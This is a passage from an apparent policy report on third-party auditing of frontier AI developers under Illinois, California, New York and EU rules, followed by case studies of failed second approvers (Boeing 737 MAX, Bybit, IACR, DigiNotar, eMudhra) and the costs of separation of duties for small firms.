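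The auditor checks whether the company has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which requires it to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. Because the company writes the framework, the auditor mainly checks whether it followed its own commitments. An auditor could therefore give a good report to a company that followed a weak framework. The Act also requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have the power to do their job, but it does not require the auditor to test a model.

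*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Skadden, describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but the Act's wording is narrower. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15, so an auditor who keeps to Section 10 would review the company's incident procedures but might not check whether it reported incidents on time.

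A company that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost about $1 million, so the fine alone may not deter a company with something to hide.

New York's final RAISE Act left out an audit requirement that was in the original bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* lists third-party audits among the requirements, but it was written while the bill was waiting for the governor's decision.

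The current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which repealed and replaced the earlier version, supports MultiState's account. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must state how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. The Act does not require them to hire an outside evaluator, so a developer could presumably comply by reporting that none took part. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the amended law in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

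Even specialists' summaries have not kept up with the amendments. Levi and colleagues' guide, published in July, describes New York's law as having a test based on $100 million of computing costs and a catastrophe threshold of 100 people. The amended law has no cost test and, like Illinois's, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

California's main frontier law, SB 53, has no equivalent of the Illinois audit, and neither does New York's RAISE Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. California added two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

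The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would change the state's approach by requiring large developers to hire a third-party verifier every year. As in Illinois, the verifier would check whether the company had followed its framework. It would also check whether the company's public statements about catastrophic risk matched the verifier's findings.

### Who may do the audit

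In Illinois, the developer judges whether an auditor is qualified, and no official approves the choice in advance. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety.

The Act also forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. This plainly rules out an auditor that owns the developer's shares. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether the term covers a large consulting contract or free computing credits like those METR received from OpenAI. The Act does not prohibit an auditor's staff from taking jobs with the developer, or limit how many years in a row one firm can do the audit.

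California goes into more detail about conduct. Under the law reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" from 2029 without joining a state registry. The term covers audits of the internal controls and processes that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Registered auditors must follow several rules on independence:

- They may not have a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count.
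- They may not audit anything that they materially helped to design, build or run.
- Nobody working on an audit may look for a job with the client until that work is over.
- Nobody may work on an audit if they had a significant role in its subject matter as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.

An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final text lets an auditor start working for the client right after the audit, provided they did not discuss the job beforehand. That is a weak safeguard, because an auditor who hopes for an offer has a reason to be agreeable even if nobody mentions it.

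A stricter rule would have drawbacks in such a small field. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, discloses that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to California's emergency services office, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. If a year's ban followed every audit, some of the people best able to do the work might refuse it.

Joining the registry will show little about an auditor's skill. Applicants supply their contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and an account of their methods. They don't take an examination, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The registry is useful mainly because people can report misconduct and the state can then remove the auditor. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead of most of these rules.

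California's other law, SB 813, adds an optional mark of quality for auditors. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to work out by January 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, manage their conflicts of interest, and are free from operational or managerial dependence on the companies they assess. It must also set up procedures for deciding when to suspend or end a designation. The working groups that advise it must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the audited companies will have a say in the criteria for their auditors.

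Early drafts of SB 813, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let private bodies certify AI models, and a certificate would have been a defence against claims for injury or damage. Lawmakers weakened that defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then removed the presumption. A later draft, described in the California State Assembly's *SB 813*, would have had the state write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for audits, but lawmakers dropped both. Under the law they passed, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

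Removing the legal protection probably made the law safer. If a certificate had protected developers from lawsuits, they would have had a strong reason to look for whichever body granted it most easily. But removing the protection also left developers with less reason to hire a designated organisation.

### Whether evaluators should need a licence

Until 2029, the New York bill would let developers choose any verifier without a financial stake. After that, they could hire only verifiers accredited by an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office could revoke accreditation, decide how much access verifiers must get, and bar verifiers' employees from joining a frontier developer for a time after they leave. This accreditation would be close to a licence, whereas California's registry is open to anyone who files the paperwork and pays.

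In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic would probably be among the companies evaluated, so it has an interest in how freely those companies can choose their evaluators.

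The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. A federal law could therefore displace the Illinois audit. To avoid duplication, Illinois lets developers follow federal requirements instead, but only if those include independent audits at least roughly equivalent to its own.

The argument for licensing auditors is that someone other than the customer should decide who is competent. A licence is also valuable to auditors, and the state can revoke it but their clients cannot. This should make auditors more willing to report problems, provided the state checks their work.

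The main objection to licensing AI auditors is that a good examination is hard to write when experts have not yet settled the subject. The Center for Democracy and Technology considers it "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and sees little agreement about which risks matter most. A licensing body might therefore reward neat paperwork, or lock in the methods of the first firms to apply. Licensing could also reduce the already small supply of evaluators.

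A licence alone would not end a company's power over its auditor, because the company could still choose the most lenient licensed firm. The threat of being struck off did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

### Who pays

The Illinois Act, SB 813 and the New York bill all let the audited company pay the auditor but forbid payment that depends on the audit's result. SB 813 specifies "reasonable market rates", which should rule out an extravagant fee meant to buy goodwill. None of the three sets a minimum fee, so a company could pay too little for the auditor to do the job properly.

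The ban stops clients from paying auditors a bonus for a clean report. But the prospect of next year's contract is a larger incentive, and the ban doesn't affect it. An auditor on a fixed fee of $1 million a year has $5 million at stake over five years if the client is free to leave, and the auditor knows this even if the client never mentions it.

### Who sees the result

In Illinois, the auditor delivers its report to the developer. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

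The Act gives state officials no right to an unredacted audit report. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may make the same redactions in what it shows them. Elsewhere, the Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so it apparently expected officials to obtain some.

The auditor has more access than the state. It must receive everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions help prevent leaks, but an auditor who cannot keep notes will find it harder to defend a disputed finding.

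The New York bill would give the developer less control. The verifier would publish the summary instead of the developer, and would check whether the developer's redactions in its safety documents were justified. State officials could inspect the full report on request, but the public could not obtain it through a records request.

AB 1405 requires California's registered auditors to give their report to the company they audit, but does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. A company can therefore keep an unfavourable report private unless another law requires disclosure. The report must list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in the evidence. Auditors must keep their supporting documents for at least ten years. Designated organisations under SB 813 report to the state every year on their methods, governance and funding,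 but not on what they found at each company.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies in Europe

The European Union regulates particular uses of AI as well as large models. Its AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a high-risk system goes on the market, and Article 43 sets out who performs it.

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, such as screening job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan, the provider assesses its own system. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, the symbol that shows a product meets EU rules. It must keep the documents for ten years so that authorities can inspect them, but no outsider has to approve the system before it goes on the market.

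The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions. A provider that has fully applied the official European technical standards may either assess the system itself or use a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. If the standards don't exist or the provider hasn't fully applied them, it must use a notified body.

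AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts, goes through the assessment procedure for those products. Whether a notified body takes part therefore depends largely on those safety rules.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed all of this. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

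Notified bodies face stricter rules than auditors in Illinois. They must be independent of the provider and its competitors, may not help design or sell the systems they assess, and may not offer consultancy that would compromise their judgement. They can demand access to training data and, if other methods have failed, to the model itself.

The provider can normally choose any suitable notified body and pays its fees, but the Act makes it harder to shop around. The provider must declare that it has not made the same application to another body, and each notified body must tell the others about approvals it has refused or withdrawn. A provider can still apply to a second body after a refusal, but that body should know about the refusal. For biometric systems meant for the police or for immigration and asylum authorities, a public authority acts as the notified body, so the provider cannot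 choose its assessor.

### External evaluators in the Code of Practice

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of the most powerful ones can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test these models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A company may skip the external tests if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed a full assessment. It may also skip them if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none, for instance after a public call that was open for 20 working days. In that second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

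The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it lets the company judge whether the applicants were good enough. The company must explain its reasons to the EU's AI Office, which receives the company's report on the model and any available reports from the evaluators.

The AI Office can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf, a power that none of the American laws discussed here provides. The company cannot choose or replace those experts. The Office may use this power only in certain circumstances, such as when the company's response to an information request is insufficient, so these evaluations are not regular audits.

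### Can the company choose, pay and replace its auditor?

| Rules | Choose? | Pay? | Replace? | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | Yes, if neither has a financial interest in the other | Yes | Yes | The public and the state, with the company's redactions |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 (no duty to have an audit) | Yes, but only registered auditors for covered audits from 2029 | Yes | Yes | The company |
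| New York, from 2027 (no duty to have an audit) | Yes | Yes | Yes | The public learns how far evaluators were involved |
| New York bill A. 11636 (proposed) | Yes, but only accredited verifiers from 2029 | Yes | Yes | The state can inspect the full report; the public gets the verifier's summary |
| EU notified bodies | Usually | Yes | Yes, but other bodies learn of refusals | The company, and authorities on request |
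| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Yes | The AI Office |

Nearly all the answers are yes. Most entries under "Replace" reflect the absence of a rule. Illinois, for example, requires a developer to retain an auditor each year but does not require it to keep the same one or give a reason for changing. A developer could also dismiss an auditor who asked awkward questions early on and hire another, as long as an auditor completed that year's audit.

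Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before the duty begins, so that they can find and fix problems early. This is sensible and may well make a company safer. But the Act does not appear to require developers to publish the results of voluntary trials, so a developer could hold trials with three firms and choose the most lenient one for the official audit. The public would see only the official report.

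### The case for letting companies choose

A developer probably knows which evaluators can understand its systems, and it bears much of the loss if one of them leaks its model. An official who assigned auditors from a list might choose a firm that had never handled model weights. The developer could also agree on security arrangements faster with a firm it knows well, which matters because an audit can go out of date within weeks.

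Some companies also want a strict auditor, because a sceptical bank or hospital will trust a report from a firm known to be tough more than one from a firm that approves everybody. This works only if customers can tell strict auditors from lenient ones, and the annual reports on methods under SB 813 might help them do so.

An agency that picks the auditor could also use the choice for political ends, to punish a company that has criticised the government or to help a favoured competitor. Developers might then tell the auditor as little as the law allowed. Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. If companies saw the auditor as a political appointee, that could damage the trust this approach relies on.

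### The case against

These arguments are more convincing for voluntary evaluations than for compulsory audits. A company that volunteers usually wants to learn something or persuade somebody, but a company that needs an audit to avoid a fine may only want a document that satisfies the attorney general, and the least demanding auditor is enough for that.

The Illinois rules also resemble Gujarat's old system, in which factories chose and paid their auditors, but they lack its three-year limit on keeping the same firm. Illinois does require the report to name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. A public report on a famous company will also attract more readers than one on a textile factory, but those readers will still have no second set of measurements to compare it with.

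Lawmakers could reduce the developer's influence without giving officials complete control. The developer could propose several qualified firms, and the state could draw one at random. The developer could also pay the auditor through the state. Illinois and New York already plan to charge large frontier developers a share of the cost of administering their laws. They could collect audit fees in a similar way, although they would probably need new legislation.

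A smaller change would be to require AI developers to disclose when they replace an auditor. When a company listed on an American stock exchange changes its financial auditor, securities rules require it to announce the change within four business days and disclose certain disagreements with the former auditor. The former auditor must then state whether it agrees with the company's account. Under a similar rule for AI audits, developers could still choose and pay their auditors, but readers of a new auditor's report could find out why the previous one left.

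## Case reports of failed second key holders and issuers

The new AI laws mostly let companies choose their auditors. American aviation rules go further and let an aircraft manufacturer's own employees carry out some of the regulator's checks. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case where that arrangement failed. Five other cases from outside AI show different ways a second party can fail.

### Boeing's employees and the regulator's checks

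The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before American airlines can fly it. The agency has too few engineers to examine every part, so it delegates much of the work to "authorised representatives" employed by the manufacturer. These representatives give approvals on the FAA's behalf, but those at Boeing depended on the company for their pay and careers.

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the regulator about MCAS.

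The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) announced the results of the main congressional inquiry. The committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among Boeing's managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". In its preliminary findings, the committee had named conflicts of interest among the authorised representatives as one of five main problems.

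Business Jet Traveler describes a case of this conflict from 2016, when one representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA. Boeing did not change the design enough to resolve the concerns. The representative had noticed a possible problem, so the failure was more in reporting than in expertise. An independent checker would normally have reported to the regulator and the manufacturer at the same time.

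Years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, while federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee called it inexcusable that Boeing had withheld this result, but accepted that no rule had required Boeing to tell its customers or the FAA. A more independent representative might not have helped if Boeing had never shown that person the result.

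The FAA also did not always use the independence it had. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the agency sometimes overruled its own technical experts. An outside body can therefore approve a product even after its own staff find a problem.

The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and the FAA disputed part of its diagnosis. FAA head Stephen Dickson told Congress that the certification system was not broken, Good Morning America reported. The agency also said its processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", in a statement quoted in AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. That is a fair point about the average design, but it is less reassuring about designs from a manufacturer that is rushing and concealing problems, where an independent check matters most.

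Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, the FAA must approve each new representative who works on aircraft design, and the manufacturer's supervisors may not interfere with the representatives' work. Boeing also reorganised the unit so that its members had more protection from ordinary managers. But in February 2024 an expert panel set up under the Act found that Boeing could still retaliate against the representatives, particularly through pay and the order of layoffs, which left them with little financial independence.

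The FAA also took back a narrower task, issuing the final certificate for each aircraft before delivery, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of this task to Boeing, and the two began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare its own inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's inspectors. The arrangement is somewhat like the repeat readings in Gujarat, although the two teams inspect different aircraft.

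An AI company whose own safety staff certified its models for a regulator would have much the same problem. The 2020 reforms suggest some partial remedies, such as having the regulator approve those staff and letting them contact it directly. The reforms also show how hard it is to protect employees from the company that sets their pay.

### Three signers and one screen at Bybit

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, appeared to divide duties much better. It kept most of its ether, a digital currency, in an offline "cold wallet". *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that moving money out required at least three people to sign with separate keys.

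On 21 February 2025, the signers approved what they thought was a routine transfer to another of the exchange's wallets. They had signed a change that gave thieves control of the cold wallet, so the thieves didn't have to steal any of the signers' keys. The thieves took more than $1.4 billion in assets, including 401,347 ether, in the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded.

All the signers had prepared and viewed the transaction through Safe{Wallet}, a service from another company. Attackers altered the service so that it showed the signers one transaction and gave them a different one to sign. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation acknowledged that the attackers had got in through the computer of one of its developers, and attributed the theft to Lazarus, a hacking group backed by North Korea. CTech reported that the forensic firm Sygnia found the attack had not begun with a breach of Bybit's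 own systems.

The separation at Bybit was nominal because the signers shared a source of information. More signers help only if each has some chance of seeing the real transaction, and a fourth or fifth signer using the same screen would probably have approved it too. Under Wu and colleagues' method, the supplier of the screen would have counted as a separate party with power over the result, since it provided nearly everything the signers relied on to approve the transaction.

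The signers' own devices could have given them a second view of the transaction, but *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (Trail of Bits, 2025) explains that the devices were limited by "blind signing", in which a signer approves a transaction on a device that doesn't show in readable form what the transaction will do. Trail of Bits recommends checking the transaction on a separate machine before signing. This only helps if that machine runs different software and gets the transaction from the signing device or another independent source. A second laptop open at the same website would have shown the same false transfer.

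Bybit replaced the missing ether within a few days, using loans and purchases, so its customers could still withdraw their money. The exchange bore the loss, which no deposit insurance covered. Safe tightened control over its releases. CryptoSlate's *Safe's internal investigation reveals developer's laptop breach led to Bybit hack* lists limits on which developers can reach sensitive systems, a split between those who handle source code and those who manage the servers, and several reviews before any change goes live. Bybit's three signatures had depended on separation of duties at Safe, its supplier, and compromising one developer's computer was enough to get around it.

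The same thing could happen to the two founders if they both approved new models through their hosting company's website. The clinic would be no safer with a third key if its employee used that website too.

### One lost key at the cryptographers' association

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had the opposite problem. It couldn't count its own votes, even though nobody broke into its system and the rule worked as designed.

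In the 2025 election, members voted for three directors and four officers from 17 October to 16 November, according to IACR (2025). They used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts every ballot. Three members of the election committee acted as trustees, each with a separate key, and all three keys were needed to decrypt the result. This was meant to stop any two trustees from colluding to decrypt the votes, according to the association's statement quoted by Turner in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*.

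After voting closed, two trustees supplied their part of the decryption. The third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost the key. IACR called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", cancelled the election and ran a new one from 21 November to 20 December. The loss caused a month's delay and a second round of voting, which is mild compared with the other cases. The same rule could do much more harm if the key protected the only backup of a model or was needed for an urgent repair.

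For the second vote, IACR adopted a 2-of-3 rule, wrote clearer instructions for trustees, and replaced Yung, who had resigned, with Michel Abdalla. Abdalla was the association's president, and his post was one of the seven up for election. Under the 2-of-3 rule he couldn't decrypt anything alone, but a trustee from outside the board would have been less connected to the result.

Commenters on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* asked whether the new rule would let two trustees collude. It would. Lowering the number of trustees needed to decrypt the votes makes lockout less likely, but it also makes collusion and theft easier.

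Whether that is a good trade depends on what the keys can do. In Helios, trustees publish mathematical proofs that they decrypted the votes correctly, so two dishonest trustees could read people's ballots but could not announce a false result without being detected. Voters might reasonably prefer a small risk of that serious privacy breach to a much larger risk of having no result. If the keys control the release of an AI model, two colluding holders could release a dangerous one, and a higher threshold might be worth some delays.

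A rule that requires every key holder to take part also gives each of them a veto. Nothing suggests that Yung lost the key deliberately. But in a company whose key holders trusted each other less, a founder could block a release by claiming to have lost the key, and the others would struggle to disprove it. The founders could reduce both problems by leaving a sealed spare key with a lawyer, who would hand it over only under conditions they had agreed in advance. However, the lawyer could also lose or misuse the key.

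Expertise evidently didn't prevent this. IACR's members include many of the people who invented these systems, and in June 2024 IACR had posted the abstract of a paper warning that using election trustees is "more challenging than it might seem" (IACR, 2024). A small company that uses a divided key should probably rehearse a recovery from time to time, which can reveal a missing key while there is still time to replace it.

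### DigiNotar and the weakest issuer

The first three cases involve people who approve or judge something. An external issuer can also fail, and the damage can reach people who have never heard of the issuer.

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached the real website. In 2011, browsers accepted a certificate for almost any site from any issuer on their list, so Google's users depended on DigiNotar even though Google was not its customer.

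This is a 1-of-*n* rule, in which one failed issuer is enough to break the system. Suppose a browser trusts 100 issuers and each has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one is compromised that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Adding another issuer, even one this reliable, raises that chance.

*DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), the interim report on the break-in by the Dutch security firm Fox-IT, dates the first intrusion to 17 June and DigiNotar's discovery of it to 19 June. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it found in July, but it missed one for Google and didn't tell the public about the breach. The breach became public on 29 August, after Google's browser, which carried its own list of acceptable issuers for Google's sites, warned a user in Iran.

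Investigators eventually counted 531 false certificates. Someone had used the one for Google to intercept traffic from 298,140 internet addresses, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. In *Operation Black Tulip*, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, criticised DigiNotar for not reporting the attack immediately, which had put millions of people's communications at risk. The Dutch government, which had used DigiNotar for its own online services, withdrew its trust, and the company went bankrupt that September.

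DigiNotar's servers had separate jobs, but the intruder compromised all the ones that issued certificates. The final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins et al., 2012), explains that the company generally kept its logs on those same servers and that someone had tampered with the logs. A lack of suspicious entries therefore didn't rule out misuse, and the true number of false certificates may be higher than 531.

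The case strengthened the argument for public certificate logs. Google's engineers developed these logs over the next few years, and Chrome has required them for all new certificates since 2018. An issuer can no longer keep the only list of the certificates it has issued, at least for software that requires the logs.

### Logs that nobody was watching

The logs work only if somebody reads them. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes certificates that the issuer Fina made without permission for one of Cloudflare's best-known internet addresses. The first dated from February 2024, but Cloudflare learned about them only around the start of September 2025, after outsiders spotted them. Cloudflare had helped launch the logging system and still missed these entries, so a small clinic is unlikely to do better without an automatic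 alert.

A more serious failure came to light in October 2026. Markovic (2026), in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*, describes eight certificates that the Indian issuer eMudhra used to sign other certificates. Their private keys should have been random numbers more than 100 digits long, but all were smaller than 256, and one was 4. Anyone could work them out in under a second and then forge a certificate for any website.

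eMudhra had created the keys on 30 April 2025 at a "key ceremony", a formal procedure meant to prevent mistakes of this kind. The company blamed a faulty script that had produced a second, weak set of keys with labels similar to the proper ones. Hindustan Times' *How Bengaluru company's key-making error left gaping holes in web security* (2026) reports that staff then used the weak set by mistake.

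A second issuer, Sectigo, cross-signed all eight certificates the following month, vouching for them with its own key. Sectigo was a separate company with its own staff and equipment, and it still didn't catch the fault. It presumably checked that eMudhra was entitled to the certificates, but evidently nobody tried to guess the keys. A second approval gives little protection against faults that neither party's procedure looks for.

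An outside researcher known as Wayne found the problem on 17 October 2026, almost 18 months after the ceremony. Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates the same day, and eMudhra estimated that about 30,000 customer certificates needed replacing. The company found no evidence of misuse, but it apologised and left the global market for website certificates, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026). It also appointed the accounting firm KPMG as an independent reviewer, according to webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026), so once again the company under review chose its own outside reviewer. Mozilla's public record of the incident, *eMudhra* (2026), was still open on 10 November.

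Public logs would not have prevented any of this. According to an article quoted in *Compromised TLS Certificates* (Schneier, 2026), they help only after someone has issued a false certificate, and only if somebody is monitoring them. They also don't protect older devices that never check them.

The clinic can avoid the 1-of-*n* problem by naming two particular issuers and requiring the founders to provide a timestamp from both. If it accepts a timestamp from either one, the second issuer only gives a cheat another issuer to compromise. If each issuer has a 0.1% chance of compromise and the two are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million, but two services that run the same software may share its faults.

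### What these cases can and cannot establish

A case report can prove that something is possible. In February 2025, a shared screen defeated several signatures at a cost of well over a billion dollars, and investigators have traced how it happened. Before then, a security consultant could argue only that this might happen, and a busy exchange could reasonably ask whether it ever did. Other companies now have enough reason to look for the same weakness, even if nobody knows how common it is.

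The cases are poor evidence of how often separation of duties fails, because people investigate a crash or a theft, but nobody writes a report when a second signer spots a wrong account number and the first one corrects it. Bybit's signers may have stopped many mistakes before the theft. Part of the FAA's defence of its record is a complaint about this bias, and the complaint has some merit.

Counting the successes gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate, because serious failures are rare. IACR has used Helios for its elections since 2010, and has lost one result in roughly 16 annual votes, a failure rate of about 6%. With so few elections, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 30%, which would fit both a very safe system and one that fails every few years. Even that interval assumes that the earlier elections used similar rules.

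Some failures also go unrecorded. The eMudhra keys were effectively public for almost 18 months, and this came to light because one person ran a check. Other issuers may have faults that nobody has looked for. The number of known failures is therefore too low by an unknown amount, and there is almost no record of how often these controls succeed.

Investigators also have trouble establishing causes. They work backwards from the disaster, which can make the decisive mistake look more obvious than it was at the time. The House committee showed that Boeing's representatives had conflicts of interest and that information didn't reach the FAA, but it couldn't rerun the certification with independent engineers to see whether they would have stopped MCAS. Several of the other accounts come from organisations explaining their own failures. IACR had little to gain from admitting to losing a key, so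 its account is fairly credible. eMudhra's assurance that it found no misuse deserves more caution, since an attacker who guessed a key on a laptop would have left no trace at the company.

An insurer pricing these risks would learn more from ordinary records than from another famous disaster. It could ask each company how many approvals people requested, how many the second holder refused and why, and how many faulty requests the company had planted as a test. If a second holder has approved 2,000 changes in a row, the planted faults would help show whether the changes were very good or nobody was checking.

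## What separation costs small operators and what they do instead

A large AI company can usually find a second approver among its own staff. A small operator has to hire one, borrow one or do without. Besides paying any fee, the operator has to stop work while it waits for an approval, and one lost key can lock everybody out. An outside approver has to see code, test results and perhaps customers' data that the operator would rather keep private. The operator also has to find someone who understands the system and gains nothing from approving it.

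Finding a second person may be the hardest part. Many open-source software projects have only one maintainer, and they can't simply add another because "you have to convince others to join", as David Wheeler of the Linux Foundation told the software security company Socket. Wheeler considers such projects riskier, but not necessarily badly run.

Official assessors are scarce too. Team-NB, an association of European bodies that assess medical devices, warned that the procedures for designating assessors under the EU's AI Act might not start until early 2027. Wavect, a software firm that sells compliance work, tells customers to allow 8 to 14 weeks for an assessment. That is one vendor's rough estimate, but even eight weeks would be hard on a company with one product and no other income.

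### Why small firms pay a larger share

Much of the cost is the same for a company of any size. An evaluator has to learn how the founders' model works before testing it, and this takes about as long whether they have one clinic as a customer or a hundred. Suppose the fixed cost is *F*, annual revenue is *R*, and all other assurance costs are a constant fraction *v* of revenue. Then

**share of revenue spent on assurance = F / R + v**

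A fixed cost of €20,000 is 10% of annual revenue for a firm that earns €200,000, but 0.1% for a firm that earns €20 million.

BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists the prices that the British certification company plans to charge for assessments under the AI Act. A company with one site would pay an application fee of €6,535, and one with more than a hundred sites would pay €10,890. BSI takes 20% off for the smallest firms, but the fee is still far from proportional to size.

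Staff are also a fixed cost. One extra reviewer increases a workforce of a hundred by 1% and a workforce of two by 50%. A solo operator can't use the two-party control that Anthropic recommended to small labs in 2023, because it depends on asking a coworker for access.

### What American companies pay for an outside check

Some of the best measurements of what separation costs come from financial law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the managers of every American public company to assess their own controls over financial reporting. Larger companies must also pay an independent auditor to test those controls and report on the managers' assessment. Comparing larger companies with smaller ones gives some idea of what it costs to add an outsider to a self-assessment.

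The US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) tracked audit fees at 98 companies that lost their exemption from the outside check between 2019 and 2023. The median fee rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. It had risen by $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies asked their auditors for a trial run, and it rose by another $47,000 the year after. In a separate calculation that adjusted for revenue, companies subject to the check paid 19% more in audit fees than exempt ones.

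GAO warns that its sample doesn't represent all public companies. Auditors also don't bill separately for this work, so the change in the total fee is only a proxy for its cost. The fee leaves out the company's own staff time, which can be substantial. One biotechnology company expected that losing its exemption would raise its audit fee from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

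The dollar amounts don't apply to the founders' companies, which are far smaller than these, but the pattern probably does. GAO cites two studies in which smaller companies spent more on compliance as a share of their assets. One reason is that a large company can build controls its auditor can rely on, while a small company's auditor may have to do more testing.

### What small organisations lose to fraud

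*Occupational Fraud 2026* (ACFE, 2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, gives some idea of what weak controls cost. The association's members described 2,402 frauds by employees, managers and owners that they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $126,000 in organisations with fewer than 100 employees, and between $100,000 and $123,000 in larger ones. The gap was wider in the 2018 edition, in which small businesses lost a median of $200,000 and the rest $104,000 (Journal of Accountancy, 2018). But a small firm has less money to absorb a loss of the same size.

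Small organisations were much less likely to have any of the 18 controls in the survey. These are some of the differences:

| Control | Fewer than 100 employees | 100 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit of the accounts | 51% | 91% |
| Management review | 41% | 79% |
| Internal audit department | 38% | 92% |
| Hotline for reporting fraud | 24% | 85% |
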